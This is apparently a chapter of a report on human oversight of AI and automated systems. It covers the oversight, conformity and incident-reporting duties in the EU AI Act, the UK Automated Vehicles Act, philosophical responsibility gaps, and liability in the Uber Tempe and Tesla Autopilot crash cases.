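Suppose a reporting system covers 80% of the failures that matter, investigators correctly identify the cause of half of these, and companies fix 75% of the causes identified. Then only 30% of the failures that matter lead to a correction (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.3). Fixing every identified cause would raise this only to 40%, because the other 60% of failures are either not reported or not correctly diagnosed.

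Coverage is poor for Level 2 cars whose manufacturers never learn of a crash. Detection fails when investigators mistake the cause or the company withholds evidence. Remediation can fail even when the problem is known, as when Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones after the company had made corrections. Other organisations cannot learn from an investigation if authorities keep the findings to themselves, as the Pentagon has so far done with the school strike in Minab. For this reason, Manheim and Homewood argue against letting companies keep accidents secret or settle claims without establishing fault.

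Publishing an investigation matters more when the company responsible leaves the business, because most of the benefit then has to come from other companies' designs. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing cost and competition, but other companies can use the findings because Cruise published the reports.

A correction can also come too late. A second 737 MAX crashed before Boeing had changed the software that contributed to both accidents. Manheim and Homewood consider later review not enough to protect against a loss of control over AI systems, especially where an accident could kill people or a more general system could cause a larger disaster. If the first failure could be catastrophic, people have to prevent it with controls that work before or during use.

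## Who has which duties in law, and who answers when control fails?

Controls that work before or during use cost money, and a company might not provide them unless the law requires it to. The European Union divides this duty between the maker of an AI system and the organisation that uses it. For driverless cars, the United Kingdom has decided that a company should answer for the driving, so the person in the seat can stop watching the road. If a system kills someone despite these controls, prosecutors and courts have to decide whom to blame.

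### The duties of makers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Others serve sensitive purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, marking exams or assessing asylum claims. The Act calls the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name the *provider*, and the organisation that uses it the *deployer*. It uses "operator" for both of these, not for the person who supervises the system, who has no special title.

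The provider's main duty is in *Article 14*, which the European Commission publishes online with the amendments of July 2026. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
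- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. For software that identifies people at a distance, such as face recognition, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where this requirement would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Because these authorities are among the most likely users, the exception could remove much of the protection.

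Under *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. Neither article gives the overseer any duties of her own. If she misses an error, responsibility under the Act depends on whether the provider made the error detectable and whether the deployer chose, trained and supported her properly.

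### Who checks the maker's work

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under *Article 43*, the provider carries out this conformity assessment itself for most Annex III systems. An independent assessor, called a notified body, is involved mainly for biometric systems, and even there the provider can assess its own system if it has fully applied the official technical standards. The Commission can extend outside assessment to other Annex III systems.

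Products such as medical devices go through their usual approval procedure, which now includes the AI requirements. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a new provision under which manufacturers do not have to bring in an outside assessor solely because a product has a high-risk AI component. The provider signs a declaration of conformity and so assumes responsibility for compliance. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not.

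The FAA at least had to approve Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX. With hiring software, an authority may not look at the provider's reasoning until someone complains or an incident occurs. Reports from real use therefore matter more. Providers must collect and review experience with their systems after sale, and *Article 73* sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to national authorities:

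| Incident | Latest report after the company learns of it |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents, such as serious harm to health or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. After a death, up to 17 days could therefore pass before it has to act, compared with the 22 days between the Cruise crash and the suspension of the company's permits. The provider must investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The Commission was due to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025, and published a draft for consultation on 26 September.

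These rules leave out many of the systems that most obviously need human control. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, and it leaves motor vehicles, drones and machinery almost entirely to separate EU laws. Article 14 would therefore not cover a robotaxi, a driverless tractor or Weapon A. It mainly covers software that scores, ranks, identifies or diagnoses people.

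### Postponed dates and an unfinished standard

None of these oversight duties applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Annex III rules, which were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026.

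One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has officially recognised) is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, when the others were still in development.

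The German standards body DIN published a draft of the standard on human oversight on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft's table of contents lists clauses on how much time an overseer has to react, what to do if real-time intervention is technically impossible, how to handle overload, and how to test for automation bias. It also lists three kinds of oversight: continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. A provider might therefore be able to count some reviews after the event as human oversight, in which case the dispute over whether later judgment is control would have a practical consequence.

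Critics of the draft may have to wait for changes. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies that write the standards, decided to let AI standards skip the final vote if the public enquiry goes well, in which case any comments would go into the next version. If they do this with the oversight standard, companies could rely on a text with known faults until it is revised. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how organisations develop these standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*).

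### What Article 14 leaves undefined

Article 14 does not define "effectively". It sets no share of errors that an overseer must catch, no minimum time per case and no limit on how many cases she may handle. Oversight must be "commensurate" with the system's risks, autonomy and context, but the article gives no method for judging this. It also requires that the overseer be able to remain aware of automation bias, but a person can know about this tendency and still accept a wrong recommendation.

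Suppose a provider of hiring software recommends two minutes of human review per application, and an employer gives one trained recruiter 400 applications a day, which would take more than 13 hours to review at that pace. The employer has probably broken its duties to follow the provider's instructions and support the person overseeing the software, although Article 26 also preserves its freedom to organise its resources. If the instructions had not mentioned review time, the employer could argue that it had done everything the provider asked. How well the Act protects applicants may therefore depend on how specific the provider's instructions are.

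The article also does not specify what should happen if nobody can oversee a system effectively, a question that Gaube and colleagues list as unresolved. A strict reading forbids selling such a system, because providers must design high-risk systems that people can effectively oversee. Under a more lenient reading, based on the words "appropriate and proportionate", the provider need only do what is feasible. Lawmakers had a reason to avoid exact figures, because a time limit suited to exam marking would make no sense for a power grid. But most providers assess themselves, so they are the first to interpret the rule, and they profit from reading it leniently.

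### The United Kingdom's authorised company

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government may authorise a vehicle for automated use, without requiring a person to watch it, if it passes a "self-driving test". The authorisation must identify the features that allow the vehicle to drive itself. The government intends to require these vehicles to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver.

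Each authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company responsible for how it drives. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that the person in the driver's seat is immune from criminal liability for how the vehicle is driven while the automated feature is on. Insurers pay victims' claims under a 2018 law. The government can order a company that has broken the rules to compensate road users, even for "inconvenience" or "annoyance". Withholding safety information from the regulator, as Cruise did in California, can be a crime under the Act.

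In principle, the company answers for the driving because it can change the software and the person in the seat cannot. This reasoning is weakest when the car asks the person to take over. Her immunity ends when the time allowed for the handover runs out, and she is then liable as an ordinary driver, whether or not she has understood the traffic around her. Regulators therefore have to allow enough time for a slow or distracted person, or she may be held liable for a situation the software created.

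The Act is coming into force in stages:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 May 2024 | The Act completes its passage through Parliament |
| 15 May 2026 | Permit scheme for automated taxi and bus services comes into force |
| 22 May 2026 | Applications open for a pilot scheme |
| 17 June to 9 September 2026 | Consultation on draft safety principles |
| 7 January 2027 | Limits on advertising cars as "self-driving" take effect |

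Most of these dates come from Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), which says much of the Act still depended on further regulations at the end of July. In *Green light for self driving cars* (2024), Lewis Silkin expected self-driving cars on UK roads by 2026. Highways News' *Government launches Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* reports that the government's programme now aims for 2027. The new immunity will have little effect until the government can authorise vehicles under the Act.

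The advertising rules address the opposite error, in which a driver thinks she can stop watching when she cannot. From January, companies may not use words such as "driverless" or "autonomous" to describe a car that a driver must still supervise. The driver of such a car remains liable for how it drives.

### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly answer for what an autonomous system does. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article. People normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if they could predict and control its behaviour. A manufacturer that fits a lift with a weak cable meets both conditions. But if a machine keeps learning during use, its maker may be unable to predict what it will do, and its user may understand it even less. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines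 or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon commits a war crime, the possible culprits are its programmers, the commander who deployed it and the weapon itself. The programmers could not predict the act and may have warned the army of the risk. The commander did not choose the target. The weapon cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow held that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, and concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

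The usual reply is that programmers and commanders know they cannot predict the machine, so releasing it anyway is a choice, like a drunk driver's choice to drink before driving. That makes them responsible if the release was reckless, but not if everyone tested the system carefully, the risk was reasonable and the machine still did something terrible. The law can still make a company pay in such cases through strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, but the victim's family may also want someone to blame.

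The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish found that people often blame someone when control fails, but tend to blame the wrong person. In 2019 she described this as a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, which many people attributed to operator error. A light in the control room had gone out when the system signalled a valve to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve was shut, but it had stuck open.

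In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Nanda Htin describes a similar trap for social workers who use risk scores. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child comes to harm, but also blame them if they follow the software and it discriminates.

### Who answered for the Tempe crash

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber over the death in Tempe. In 2020 a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with the victim's family out of court.

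Htin treats the Uber operator as a "liability sponge" who took the blame for a faulty design, and attributes her distraction to the way attention fades during passive monitoring. This is only partly convincing. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who were trying to control the reactor but had a misleading display, she had a clear view of the road and a working brake, while a television show played on her phone. She could have prevented the death by doing her job, so it was reasonable to hold her partly responsible for it.

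However, Uber had more ways to prevent the crash than the operator did. It could have kept a second person in the car or watched its own videos, and it knew that some operators used their phones. The operator had real power over the outcome and received criminal blame, but Uber, which had the most power, did not.

Uber was not charged because a prosecutor has to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, which is easier against one person on video than against a company where many employees each made a small part of the decision. The NTSB had to establish only what contributed to the crash. This difficulty of proof also means that a company can reduce its exposure to criminal law by spreading its decisions among many people while leaving the final act to one.

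### The Tesla verdict

A civil court can divide fault between several parties. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing next to the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend. The driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

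On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, and Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. The driver had settled with the victims separately. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside.

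Tesla argued that the driver alone had caused the crash. The victims' lawyers replied that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. The jury's division of responsibility seems to match reasonably well what each party could have done to prevent the crash. The driver could have stopped the car by putting his phone away, watching the road and braking, which justifies his larger share. Tesla could have made Autopilot unavailable on that road or detected his inattention sooner. The NTSB had recommended in 2017, after the fatal crash in Williston, that carmakers do both, so Tesla had known about the problem for more than a year before this crash.

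The percentages are still a jury's judgment about a single crash. The driver could control only one car, whereas Tesla could change the software in every car it had sold. The punitive damages reflect this difference better than the 33% does, because they are meant to change how a company behaves.

### Should operators be liable?

The best argument for holding operators liable is that they are sometimes the last people who can prevent a death. A safety driver in a test car has less reason to put her phone away if she faces no penalty. She has also accepted the task, usually for pay, and other road users rely on her to perform it. If the law excused her whenever her employer was also at fault, almost no safety driver would be held liable.

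But a penalty can influence only what a person is able to choose. The threat of prison can deter an operator from watching television, but it can't make her able to stay fully alert through weeks of uneventful driving. Htin argues that when regulators require a task that people cannot reliably perform, they in effect require a breach of duty. Blaming the operator for such a lapse also makes it cheaper for the company to leave the design as it is.

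The law can act on both arguments by asking about each party separately. US courts sometimes use a formula named after the judge Learned Hand, under which it is negligent to omit a precaution if

*B < P × L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a fatal crash costs $10 million and each test car has a 0.5% chance of one per year. These invented figures show what the formula would require:

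| Precaution | Yearly cost per car | Chance of a fatal crash falls to | Expected saving | Negligent to omit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator puts her phone away | Almost nothing | 0.2% | $30,000 | Yes |
| Company reviews the cabin videos | $2,000 | 0.3% | $20,000 | Yes |
| Company adds a second operator | $60,000 | 0.1% | $40,000 | No |

The operator and the company are both negligent here, and neither can avoid liability by blaming the other. But the result depends on the estimates. If a second operator cost only $35,000, the company would have to provide one.

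Htin thinks the formula breaks down when software detects patterns that no person can see, because verifying its output would take practically infinite effort. That is true for a doctor checking a single result, but the hospital can, with modest effort, compare a few hundred results with what later happened to the patients. This is a reason to place the duty on the hospital and the developer and leave the doctor responsible only for errors she could have noticed.

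Htin proposes roughly that. Organisations that deploy AI would be negligent if they put a person in the loop without designing the work around human abilities and training that person for the system's failures. If a system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume the developer negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised standard. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, contains a related presumption for cases in which technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

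The weak point is the defence that a developer followed a standard. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond at once to a runaway stabiliser was consistent with FAA guidance but wrong. A developer could likewise follow every step of a risk-management standard without testing whether an overseer can catch the system's mistakes. To prevent this, courts could accept the defence only from developers who have tested their systems with realistic users and failures.
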